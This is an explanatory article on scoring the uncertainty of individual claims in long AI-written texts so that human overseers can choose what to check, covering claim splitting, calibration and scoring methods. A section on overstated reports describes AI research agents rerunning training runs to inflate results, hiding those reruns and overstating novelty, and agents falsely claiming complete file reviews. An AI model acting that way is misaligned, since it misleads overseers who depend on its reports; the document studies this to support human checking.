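# Claim-level uncertainty in long AI outputs and its value for human checking

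## What claim-level uncertainty is and why checking time is scarce

Claim-level uncertainty is an estimate of how likely each statement in an AI-written text is to be wrong. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a biography, a market analysis or a research paper in minutes. Most of such a text is usually true, but some of it is false, and the false parts read much like the rest. A person is still responsible for the result and rarely has time to check everything. Researchers in this field want to give every statement a confidence figure so that people can check the ones most likely to be wrong.

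Several companies offer "deep research" systems, which search the web at length and then write a long report with citations. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine of these systems 100 tasks each and ran an automated fact-checker on all 900 reports. The checker picked out statements about things like numbers, dates, events and people, searched the web for evidence on each, and labelled each one right, wrong or unknown. An average report from OpenAI's system ran to about 41,000 characters and contained 46 checkable statements, of which the checker labelled 35 right, just under three wrong and about eight unknown. These counts are rough, because the checker agreed with human experts on only 73% of a sample of 80 statements. But when an expert used AI help to recheck 20 of the disagreements, the checker was right in 70% of them.

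Wang and colleagues also give each system a single factual score, the share of its statements that are right. Three of the systems come out almost level:

| System | Share right | Statements per report | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 76.4% | 25 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI | 76.2% | 46 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6% | 87 | 4.2 | 16.2 |

Somebody who checks an average Gemini report nevertheless faces about 20 doubtful statements, compared with six in a DeepSeek report, and the percentage doesn't show which ones they are. A general warning on the whole text would be even less useful, because it would apply to nearly every text and give no reason to check one sentence before another. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared AI-written health conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which are standard summaries of medical evidence. Depending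 on the system, 94 to 100% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that the review did not support.

The errors in one text can also differ in kind. *DECK* (2026), which sorts model errors by the model's confidence and consistency, offers the example of a biography that repeats a common misconception in one place and invents obscure dates in another. A model will probably repeat the misconception however often somebody asks, while invented dates tend to change from one attempt to the next. One figure for the biography would average over two quite different problems. (The experiments in *DECK* covered only short answers, so the biography is an illustration and not a finding.)

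### Claims, spans and steps

A claim is one statement in an output that a reader can judge true or false on its own. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) also requires that a claim make a single factual assertion, make sense without the rest of the response, and be something a checker with evidence could mark as supported, contradicted or unknown. An atomic claim carries a single piece of information and can't usefully be split further.

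*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, includes a report stating that Britain's competition regulator accepted commitments from Amazon over its marketplace and closed its investigation in February 2024. The regulator did both, but the government page that the report cited gives the date as 3 November. Only the date is wrong, so the error occupies the span "February 2024", where a span is a continuous stretch of words. Language models read and write in smaller units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. In a calculation or a proof, the natural unit is often the step, one move in a chain of reasoning.

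Granularity is the size of the unit that receives a score, anywhere from a token to a whole response. If the Amazon sentence received a single low score, a reader would know that something in it is doubtful but not which part. A low score on the date would show the reader where to look, but scoring smaller units means computing and reading more scores.

The overseer is the person who is responsible for the output and decides what to check. This may be an ordinary user, an editor, a rater or an expert reviewer. The checking budget is the number of claims the overseer can check, or the time she can spend checking. If one check takes five minutes, checking the 46 statements in an average OpenAI report takes almost four hours. An overseer with one hour can check twelve, and if she picks them at random, she will find fewer than one wrong statement on average.

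The usual remedy is to flag as doubtful any claim whose score passes some cut-off. Checking a claim that proves correct wastes a few minutes. A confident error, which is a false claim that receives high confidence, is more serious because it gets no flag and the overseer may well publish it.

### What a score can mean

A number beside a claim may represent the model's confidence in the claim, how well a particular source supports it, or whether it is true. People easily confuse these three things, but they differ in practice.

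*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) treats a long answer as a set of atomic claims. The model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, and a comparison with outside knowledge gives it a label of 0 or 1 for whether it is correct. The confidence and the label can disagree, and the paper's training method is meant to bring them closer together. Much of the earlier work did not score individual claims. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues, describes scores for a question, or for a question together with its whole answer.

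Whether a claim is true is also separate from whether its cited source supports it. The Amazon date was false, and its cited page contradicted it. But *Deep FinResearch Bench* includes a report that put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion and cited a web page that had never existed. Other sources confirm the figure. A checker who looks only at citations would reject that true claim, and would accept a false one if the cited page contained the same mistake. This is one reason Wang and colleagues had their checker search the web instead of relying on each report's references.

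The gap between support and truth is easiest to measure when the source is a set of files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by AI research agents, which run experiments and write up the results with little human help. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87 to 95% of these.

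Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that tests whether the text around a number identifies the right source. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified. It certified less than a quarter of all the claims, but annotators could also trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another. A missing certificate is thus a reason to check a claim, but weak evidence that it is false. Certification shows only that a number came from the right run, and the experiment behind it may still be unsound.

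### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be well calibrated but useless for discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove correct. Discrimination is how well ranking claims by score separates the false ones from the true ones.

Suppose a model gives ten claims a confidence of 80% each, and eight of them are true. The model is perfectly calibrated on these claims, but an overseer with time for two checks can't use the scores to choose which two, because they are all the same. Now suppose the model gives the eight true claims 70% and the two false ones 60%. Its calibration is poor, because all of the claims at 70% are true and none of those at 60% are. But an overseer who checks the lowest-scored claims first finds both errors in two checks.

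The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false claim has a more doubtful score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.5 for the ten claims at 80% and 1 for the badly calibrated set.

Discrimination matters most for deciding what to check first, while calibration matters more for deciding when to stop. An overseer who has run out of checking time can estimate how many errors remain among the unchecked claims only if the stated confidences are accurate, so that about 95% of the claims marked 95% are correct.

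### Why readers need help

Evidence suggests that an overseer without scores would struggle to spot doubtful claims by reading. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) report a series of experiments with 301 participants. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, according to the team's university, UC Irvine (2025). Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Some judged answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 to exam-style multiple-choice questions, and others judged GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions. No participant saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

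People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models' own confidence reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task, so their probabilities contained a fair amount of information about errors, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging answers on it.

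Longer explanations made matters worse, because people trusted them more but were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short version 34, while the shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence. AUROC, which measures how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest.

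The study used short questions and models that are now old. The researchers also chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time, and people had more room to overrate them than in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to longer, open-ended answers. Still, if a hundred extra words can raise readers' confidence without helping them judge whether an answer is right, a report of 41,000 characters is unlikely to make them more discerning.

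Deliberate checking sometimes fails too. One report in the Wang and colleagues sample put the training of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model, at 2,788M hours of processor time. The original paper gives 2.788M, one thousandth of that, but the human annotation marked the statement as right. Other errors leave no sign in the wording, so readers cannot notice them unless they already know the facts. Fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact tested several chatbots on 22 questions about public life. Their report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes many accurate answers, but the recurring faults included out-of-date facts presented as current and rules from one part of the UK presented as applying everywhere.

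### Reports that overstate the work behind them

Newer models still have the problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, reports a test of whether AI agents can do machine-learning research by themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better training technique. Their techniques were compared with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

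The write-ups made the research look better than it was. Both models reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a weak method look good. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Both models overstated how novel their techniques were. Owen and Bye concluded that a human would have to check all of the research carefully, which defeats much of the purpose of automating it.

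They also note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, which is a problem for claim-level scoring because it can only score claims that a write-up makes. If a paper reports a gain that the agent did measure but leaves out the dozen reruns behind it, every sentence may be true, yet the reader still comes away with a false belief.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Tosato (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs the final report was misleading. Some reports falsely claimed that the review was complete, which an overseer can check against the log of the agent's actions. Others did not disclose that some files were unopened. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

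### Two conditions for finer scores to help

Claim-level scores can save an overseer time only if they point to errors and people use them well, and neither is guaranteed.

Uncertainty scores may get worse as the units they cover get smaller. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that model confidence ranked whole lines of an output much better than it ranked the atomic units inside them. At the atomic level, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. At the bottom of that range, an overseer would do as well picking claims to check at random.

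It is also uncertain how people will respond to uncertainty flags. Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations worded to match the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared where the model was unsure. Participants then judged the answers' reliability better, but their own answers to the questions became no more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to correct the model. An overseer who can look things up is better placed to correct it. But she may also stop reading when she sees no flag, and then she will miss the errors the model made confidently.

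## Splitting a long output into claims that can be checked

Before the claims in a long text can be scored, the text has to be split into a list of claims, usually by a language model following written instructions. The model's mistakes carry through to every later stage. If it omits a claim, that claim gets no score, and if it changes a claim, the score applies to something the text didn't assert.

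### One sentence, step by step

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, compared how several methods split a sentence by GPT-4 about the education of the mathematician John Nash. Suppose another biography of Nash has just mentioned the year 1948 and covers the same ground like this:

> A rare talent, he took his bachelor's and master's degrees in mathematics that year at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University.

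The splitter first selects the parts that state facts. It drops "a rare talent" because that is an opinion, which no record could confirm or refute. It splits the rest into one claim about each degree and one about the university's name. The claims about the degrees still contain "he" and "that year", which are unclear outside the paragraph, so the splitter replaces them with the name and the date from the surrounding text. It may also have produced "John Nash had degrees in mathematics", which it removes because the other claims already contain that information. Finally, it links each claim to the words it came from.

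| Claim | Words in the sentence |
|---|---|
| John Nash earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1948. | he took his bachelor's … degrees in mathematics that year at the Carnegie Institute of Technology |
| John Nash earned a master's degree in mathematics from the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1948. | he took his … master's degrees in mathematics that year at the Carnegie Institute of Technology |
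| The Carnegie Institute of Technology is now Carnegie Mellon University. | the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University |

The links matter because the overseer reads the text, not the list. Linking is difficult here because the claims about the degrees share nearly all their words. If only the master's degree is doubtful, highlighting every word behind that claim would make the bachelor's degree look doubtful too. Words that aren't linked to any claim can show what the splitter missed. Here they are only "A rare talent", but if the splitter had missed a date, the date would be among them.

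It isn't obvious where splitting should stop. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) instructs the model to split only truly parallel elements, such as the two degrees, and never to separate a clause from its subject.

### From FActScore to Claimify

The standard method goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They called atomic claims "atomic facts", and defined the factual precision of a text as the share of these that a chosen source supports:

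factual precision = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts in the text

A model's FActScore is the average share of facts in its texts that a source supports, excluding cases where it declines to answer. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators corrected an automatic split of each biography into facts, and other annotators checked every fact against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems are long out of date, but the study also showed why whole sentences are poor units to check. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The human work cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, whose estimates came within two points of the human scores.

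The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that all facts matter equally. Biographies and Wikipedia fit the first two assumptions fairly well. The third fits most real checking poorly, because a wrong drug dose matters far more than a wrong middle name.

In 2024 Wei and colleagues extended the method to other topics with SAFE. It extracts claims with a version of FActScore's instructions, rewrites vague references, discards claims it rates as irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest with Google. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE extracted nearly everything, including "3.2 is a number". It split a sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the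 house were not a museum, one mistake would count three times. SAFE was also slow, taking 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4.

Song and colleagues' method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim must describe a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. The model's input includes up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so it can fill in names without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore found about two claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in short stories. Human raters preferred SAFE's claims to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 judgements. But the raters had to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, and avoiding such content was VeriScore's main aim. The comparison also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

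Claimify, a Microsoft Research system described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), handles ambiguity more carefully. It first removes unverifiable content, then looks for ambiguity before splitting the text into claims. The ambiguity may lie in what a word refers to, as with "they" or "next year", or in the grammar. For example, if a text credits AI with advancing "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", it is unclear whether each company advanced both or one each. Claimify assesses whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the question and the nearby sentences. If they would, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. Otherwise, it drops the whole sentence, even when other parts of it are clear. It drops between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this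 reason, depending on the model that runs it.

Dropping a sentence is sensible when calculating an average error rate, but riskier for an overseer, because a sentence without a score looks just like one without a problem. A checking tool would need to mark it as unscored. Claimify makes the context it infers easier to spot by putting it in square brackets: "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

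### Measuring a split

Metropolitansky and Larson tested four methods of splitting text into claims on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. They checked whether each claim followed from the text, whether the claims covered the text's verifiable content, and whether each claim included enough context.

One way to measure coverage is to break each sentence into small elements. A sentence about the iconic American flag and its 50 stars and 13 stripes has three elements: the flag is iconic, it has 50 stars, and it has 13 stripes. Only the last two can be verified. A splitter that returned "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" would correctly identify the sentence as factual but miss both numbers.

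A claim also needs enough context to be checked correctly. Suppose a podcast episode about electric cars includes John Smith's support for government regulation, and the splitter returns "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim reads well by itself, but a search might find him opposing regulation of healthcare, and a checker would then mark the claim as false. To test for this, Metropolitansky and Larson had a model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, then searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. A claim passed if it already had all its context or if the extra context made no important difference.

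| Splitter | Claims tested | Follow from the text | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements left out | Enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

(DnD splits and rewrites with a single instruction. The context figures are for evidence from Google.)

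VeriScore extracts claims cautiously and missed 44% of the verifiable elements, so errors in those elements could never be flagged. SAFE covered as much as Claimify but needed almost twice as many claims. No splitter did well on context, and Claimify led by only about two points. The Claimify team made these measurements itself, on a single dataset. Language models did most of the judging, although the team agreed with 97% of the coverage labels it checked by hand.

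Exact duplicates are rare. Metropolitansky and Larson removed only 452 of 73,681 claims as repeats of another claim from the same sentence. Overlapping claims are more common. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), annotators who did not know which method had produced each split rated FActScore's claims as nearly complete but gave them close to zero for uniqueness. An overseer working from such a list could check the same fact several times.

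### How splitting fails

Lost context can make a true statement look false. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer which stated that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the fall in price without the condition. Four annotators checked 451 of SAFE's claims and found about 13% of them incomplete, half of these because they had lost a condition. In a hand check reported in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), only 13 of 410 claims needed the surrounding text to make sense. But that check covered biographies and similar factual topics, while Liu and colleagues used questions from real users, and the answers to those questions contain more conditions and comparisons. It also tested only whether claims made sense on their own, so it could miss errors like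 the one in the gold claim, which still makes sense without its condition but has a different meaning.

Splitters also produce claims that the original sentence doesn't support. Wanner and colleagues tested a grammar-based method that turned the sentence about Nash's education into the claim that "the bachelor possessed a master's degree". Comparing each claim with its original sentence can catch such errors. In their study, the original sentences supported 94 to 98% of the claims from splitters that used language models, and 86% of those from the grammar-based method.

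A splitter may also silently correct a mistake. If it replaces a wrong year with the right one, the claim on the list may be true while the text remains false. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore instructs the model to copy claims exactly, even implausible or contradictory ones. This conflicts somewhat with making claims stand alone, because replacing "he" with a name requires rewriting the claim.

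Missed claims are harder to notice because they don't appear on the list. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a test that merges the claims and has a model judge whether together they support the original text. Liu and colleagues instead look for words in the answer that no claim has used. Three language models then judge whether those words contain a missing fact, and a positive judgment from any one of them is enough to flag it. This method found 85% of the missing facts that people had identified. It also raised many false alarms, but these do less harm at this stage because the next step rewrites claims and can leave a good one intact.

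Some errors lie in the relation between claims. A text that asserts "A because B" may be wrong even if A and B are both true, and a list containing only A and B leaves out the error. Liu and colleagues found an average of 24.5 extracted claims and 1.24 missing relations of time, cause or condition per answer. Their remedy is to add a claim that states the relation. *CLATTER* (2025) instructs the model to check each fact by itself and then check combinations of facts.

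True statements can also mislead without an explicit "because". *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests methods on texts made entirely of true statements, rearranged so that the order of events suggests false causes. Methods that check claim by claim had an AUROC below 0.65. Language models that read the whole text also scored below 0.65, so splitting isn't the only problem. A method that also checked the order of events did more than 8% better than the other claim-by-claim methods. Order is only one way to mislead, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that a split can preserve the truth of a text but lose what the text implies.

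### What the output leaves out

Claim-level scoring can't flag an omission, however good the splitter is. If an answer about a drug never mentions a dangerous side effect, there is no claim about it to score. The same goes for the repeated training runs that GPT-5.6 Sol left out of its write-up in the Epoch AI test.

Factual precision can even reward omission, because a model can raise its score by leaving out claims it has low confidence in. SAFE and VeriScore try to correct for this by also measuring whether an answer contains enough supported claims. VeriScore sets the target number at the median number of claims in all the models' answers to that kind of question. An answer with 10 supported claims against a target of 20 gets a recall of 50%. This penalises short answers, but an answer can still reach the target with trivia and leave out an important fact, such as a side effect.

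To find a particular omission, a checker needs a separate list of what the answer should contain. Liu and colleagues built such lists from well-rated human answers on Reddit, and from facts that four language models had stated and a search had confirmed. *Beyond Precision* (2026) takes its reference facts from documents retrieved for the question and gives important facts more weight. Either approach could give an overseer a list of points the answer may have missed. The list will still lack any fact missing from its sources, such as one that all four models overlooked.

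### How the split changes the error rate

The measured error rate of a text depends partly on the method used to split it into claims. Wanner and colleagues ran biographies of 500 people, written by each of 12 models, through several splitters and used the same fact-checker throughout. GPT-4's biographies scored from 35.6% to 56.1%, depending on the splitter. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT with every splitter except the grammar-based one, with which it scored slightly lower.

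That splitter also produced the most faulty claims, and excluding it narrows the range for GPT-4 to 51.1–56.1%. The number of claims varied much more. One language-model splitter produced 36 claims from an average GPT-4 biography and another produced 78. Multiplying these counts by the error rates gives roughly 16 and 38 unsupported claims for the same text. This difference might not matter to a researcher comparing models, but an overseer with time for twelve checks would have to choose them from very different lists.

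Some of the measured errors came from the splitters. When Wanner and colleagues removed claims that the original sentence did not support, the scores for GPT-4's biographies rose by about six to eight points.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual metrics give credit for any supported claim, even one irrelevant to the question. The study retrained one model with five methods meant to make it more accurate. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. Changing the evidence source or the model that judged the claims also affected the results more than any of the training methods did. An error rate for a long text therefore means little without knowing how the text was split and checked.

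### Choosing the unit

Splitting a claim has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about California's ban on plastic bags could be broken down until one piece is "California exists". The best size for a claim depends on how much effort a check takes and what the checker needs to see.

The smallest practical unit is usually an entity, such as a name, date or number, though *Mycelium* (2026), a study of benchmarks for detecting AI errors, also lists tests that mark single characters or words. Marking an entity doesn't require rewriting the text, and the reader sees the mark in context. This is ideal for a wrong date like the one in the Amazon example. But "1948" is neither true nor false until a reader connects it with a person and a degree, and a claim of the form "A because B" can be wrong even if every entity in it is right.

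Splitting an output into sentences is easy, and sentences are easy to read, but many contain both true and false facts. Splitting it into atomic claims separates these but makes the list much longer. In the study by Min and colleagues, the average ChatGPT biography had eight sentences and 35 facts. Checking a sentence takes longer than checking one fact, but probably not four times as long, because one page often has the evidence for several facts. For example, anyone who looks up Nash's bachelor's degree will probably find his master's degree on the same page.

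Smaller claims ought to be easier to check, but automatic checkers don't always benefit. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested several checkers with and without splitting. On statements from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitter raised the accuracy of a weak checker from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one from 80.0% to 71.1%. (These figures give equal weight to accuracy on supported and unsupported statements.) Hu and colleagues explain this with a simple model, in which splitting pays off when

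A(small) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

Here A is the checker's accuracy on small claims or on the whole text, e is the chance that a search for evidence goes wrong, and E is the combined error from splitting and from all the extra searches. Suppose e is 5%. A weak checker that is right 70% of the time on whole texts and 85% of the time on small claims gains from splitting if E is below about 22%. A strong checker, with accuracies of 90% and 93%, gains only if E is below about 8%. Hu and colleagues did not measure E or e directly, but their other experiments fit the model. Splitting helped more when they lengthened the statements and less when they shortened them.

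*MiniCheck* (2024) likewise reports no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting, at two to four times the cost. The quality of the evidence may explain part of this. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved results when each small claim came with its own matching evidence, but made little difference or worsened them when every small claim got the same evidence as the original.

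All of these studies measure whether a checker reaches the right verdict on the whole statement, but an overseer also needs to know which part is wrong. So the results are a reason to avoid needless splitting, but they don't justify going back to scoring whole texts.

One compromise is to split finely and then regroup related claims. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) grouped 5,755 atomic claims from medical answers into 2,524 "snippets". A snippet might hold a diagnosis with the findings behind it, or a cause with its effect. Facts that stand alone stay separate, and so does a false claim surrounded by true ones, because grouping could hide it. Across three datasets, automatic checkers found false statements at least as well with snippets as with atomic claims, and needed 24 to 73% fewer calls to the checking model. Among the grouped claims, the largest gains came on chains of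 cause and condition, where atomic splitting loses the most. The overall saving disappears if an expensive model does the grouping.

Iqbal and colleagues also labelled every snippet twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the particular patient. The labels differed for 4.9% of snippets, mostly in answers about individual cases. Advice can be correct in general but wrong for the person who asked. A checker may therefore need to see the original question, even when a claim has been carefully written to stand alone.

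## Scoring claims without retraining the model

Once a splitter has produced a list of claims, each claim needs a score. The methods in this section leave the model unchanged. Some use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, some compare several answers from the model, and some train a small extra module to read its internal calculations. None of them looks up facts, so they measure only the model's uncertainty.

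### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one, usually a likely one. A score built from these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. Steyvers and colleagues found that these probabilities can be informative on short questions.

Word probabilities are harder to interpret in a long text, because a word can be improbable for reasons unrelated to the facts. Suppose a model has written that John Nash "took his master's degree in" and gives 40% to "1948", 10% to "1949" and 30% to "mathematics". If it picks "1948", the year looks doubtful at 40%. But "mathematics" would have started a different true statement, so much of the remaining probability doesn't reflect doubt about the year. Probability may also be split between synonyms such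 as "took", "earned" and "received". Rare words can also make a true claim look doubtful. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "born in 1879 in Ulm", which is improbable as a string of words but can still be a solid fact.

Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to separate doubt about a fact from doubt about wording. For each word in a claim, it takes the model's most probable alternatives and has a small language model compare each one with the chosen word. Some alternatives keep the meaning, some contradict it, and some begin a different statement. The method ignores those that begin a different statement and calculates

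confidence in a word = P(same meaning) ÷ [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

where P(same meaning) includes the chosen word. In the example, "1949" contradicts "1948" and "mathematics" does not, so the confidence is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8. A choice between synonyms doesn't lower the score at all. The words then combine into a score for the claim:

uncertainty of a claim = 1 − (product of the confidence in each of its words)

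If the confidence is 0.8 for the year, 0.9 for the type of degree and 1 for everything else, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28. The method requires one answer from the main model, many quick comparisons by the small model, and access to the probabilities of words that the main model did not choose.

The method did poorly in a recent test. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) tried it on biographies and on LongFact, a set of questions about topics such as art and science. Its AUROC, averaged across five open models, was 0.65 on the biographies and 0.53 on LongFact. A cruder score, based on the least certain token in each claim, did about as well. Counting how many of five sampled answers supported each claim gave 0.85 and 0.73 on the same models.

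One likely reason is that a model chooses each word based on the words before it. If it has already written, wrongly, that a painter was a general, it then gives fairly high probabilities to the tokens in a false sentence about his battles.

*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler calculation that needs only the probabilities of the chosen tokens. It averages the token probabilities within each word, then averages each pair of neighbouring words, and uses the lowest pair average as the response's score. Suppose an unusual surname consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, next to a word at 0.90. The surname averages 0.50 and the pair 0.70. If two neighbouring words elsewhere have 0.30 and 0.20, their pair averages 0.25 and becomes the response's score. Using the lowest single token probability would have singled out the surname instead.

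On short answers, this method had an average AUROC of about 0.79 across 16 combinations of model and dataset. It was much weaker on longer responses that people had labelled for errors, with about 0.59 on one set of 899 responses and 0.60 on another of 847. Scoring each response by its least likely token did worse than guessing on both sets, at 0.43 and 0.49, probably because that token is often just an odd word in a long text. The pair method also gives only one score per response and the location of the weakest pair, so an overseer doesn't learn where else to look.

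In 2025 Yeh and colleagues released HalluEntity, a dataset that marks errors at the level of names, dates and other entities, and used it to test uncertainty scores with 17 models. Scores that relied on individual token probabilities tended to predict too many errors. Methods that took more account of context did better, though still not well. When a score over-predicts errors, an overseer with time for twelve checks uses some of them on correct but unusual names.

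The wording of a prompt can also make these scores less reliable. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation. Uncertainty scores became worse at identifying wrong answers, and with GPT-4o mini, scores based on probabilities worsened most. Scores based on agreement between answers worsened less. The study tested short answers, but users and companies often include instructions about tone in prompts for long ones too.

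### Agreement between repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT (2023) samples several new answers to the same prompt and checks whether they support the original, because invented details tend to change from one answer to the next. LUQ (2024) uses this idea to score each sentence, and its variant LUQ-atomic scores each atomic claim. These methods need only the text of the answers, so they work with any chatbot, but the extra answers cost money.

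The simplest version compares each claim with the full text of every sampled answer:

confidence in a claim = average, over the samples, of P(the sample supports the claim)

A small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another estimates the probability that each sample supports a claim. If six of ten samples clearly support the claim and the other four clearly don't, the score is close to 0.6. Only the original answer has to be split into claims, not the samples, which saves computation.

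Graph-based methods split every sampled answer into claims, merge the lists, and link each claim to every answer that supports it. A claim's score depends on its position in this network. With closeness centrality, for example, a claim scores well if only a few links separate it from all the other claims and answers. The score can therefore reflect both how many answers support a claim and whether those answers contain other widely supported claims.

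### Asking about each claim separately

Methods that give one score to a whole answer can be adapted to score individual claims. A language model writes a question for each claim, and the original model answers that question several times in fresh conversations. The method then scores those short answers as usual, and the claim receives that score.

Semantic entropy is the best-known example. Farquhar and colleagues applied it to long texts in 2024. Take the claim that Nash earned his master's degree in 1948. The question might be "When did John Nash earn his master's degree?", and suppose that ten answers fall into three meanings: seven give 1948, two give 1949 and one gives 1950. Different wordings of the same year count as one meaning. The entropy is

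−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be 0, and if they all differed it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. Entropy measures only how spread out the answers are. It would still be 0.80 if the text had given the year as 1950, although only one answer in ten agrees with that. A claim score should therefore also consider whether the claim matches the most common answer.

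Bakman and colleagues tested 19 whole-answer methods, mostly on short questions. They found the methods can be adapted to long answers but work less well on them. Averaging the scores from several methods gave a useful improvement.

The questions often cause problems. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* discusses the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. If asked "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", the model may answer comedian, writer or presenter, which are all correct, but the disagreement makes the claim look doubtful. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one right answer, but the question reveals it. Asking which professions she held would work, because only the full list is a complete answer, but that question tests the whole sentence rather than the atomic claim. Splitting text finely can therefore make this kind of scoring worse. Farquhar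 and colleagues used larger units, each containing several atomic claims, and got better results.

Asking separate questions can reveal errors that repeating the original prompt would miss. Fan and colleagues show a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a whole biography to fit. The biography prompt leads the model into the same story each time, so the sampled biographies appear to confirm one another. When the researchers ask only about the profession, the model gives inconsistent answers.

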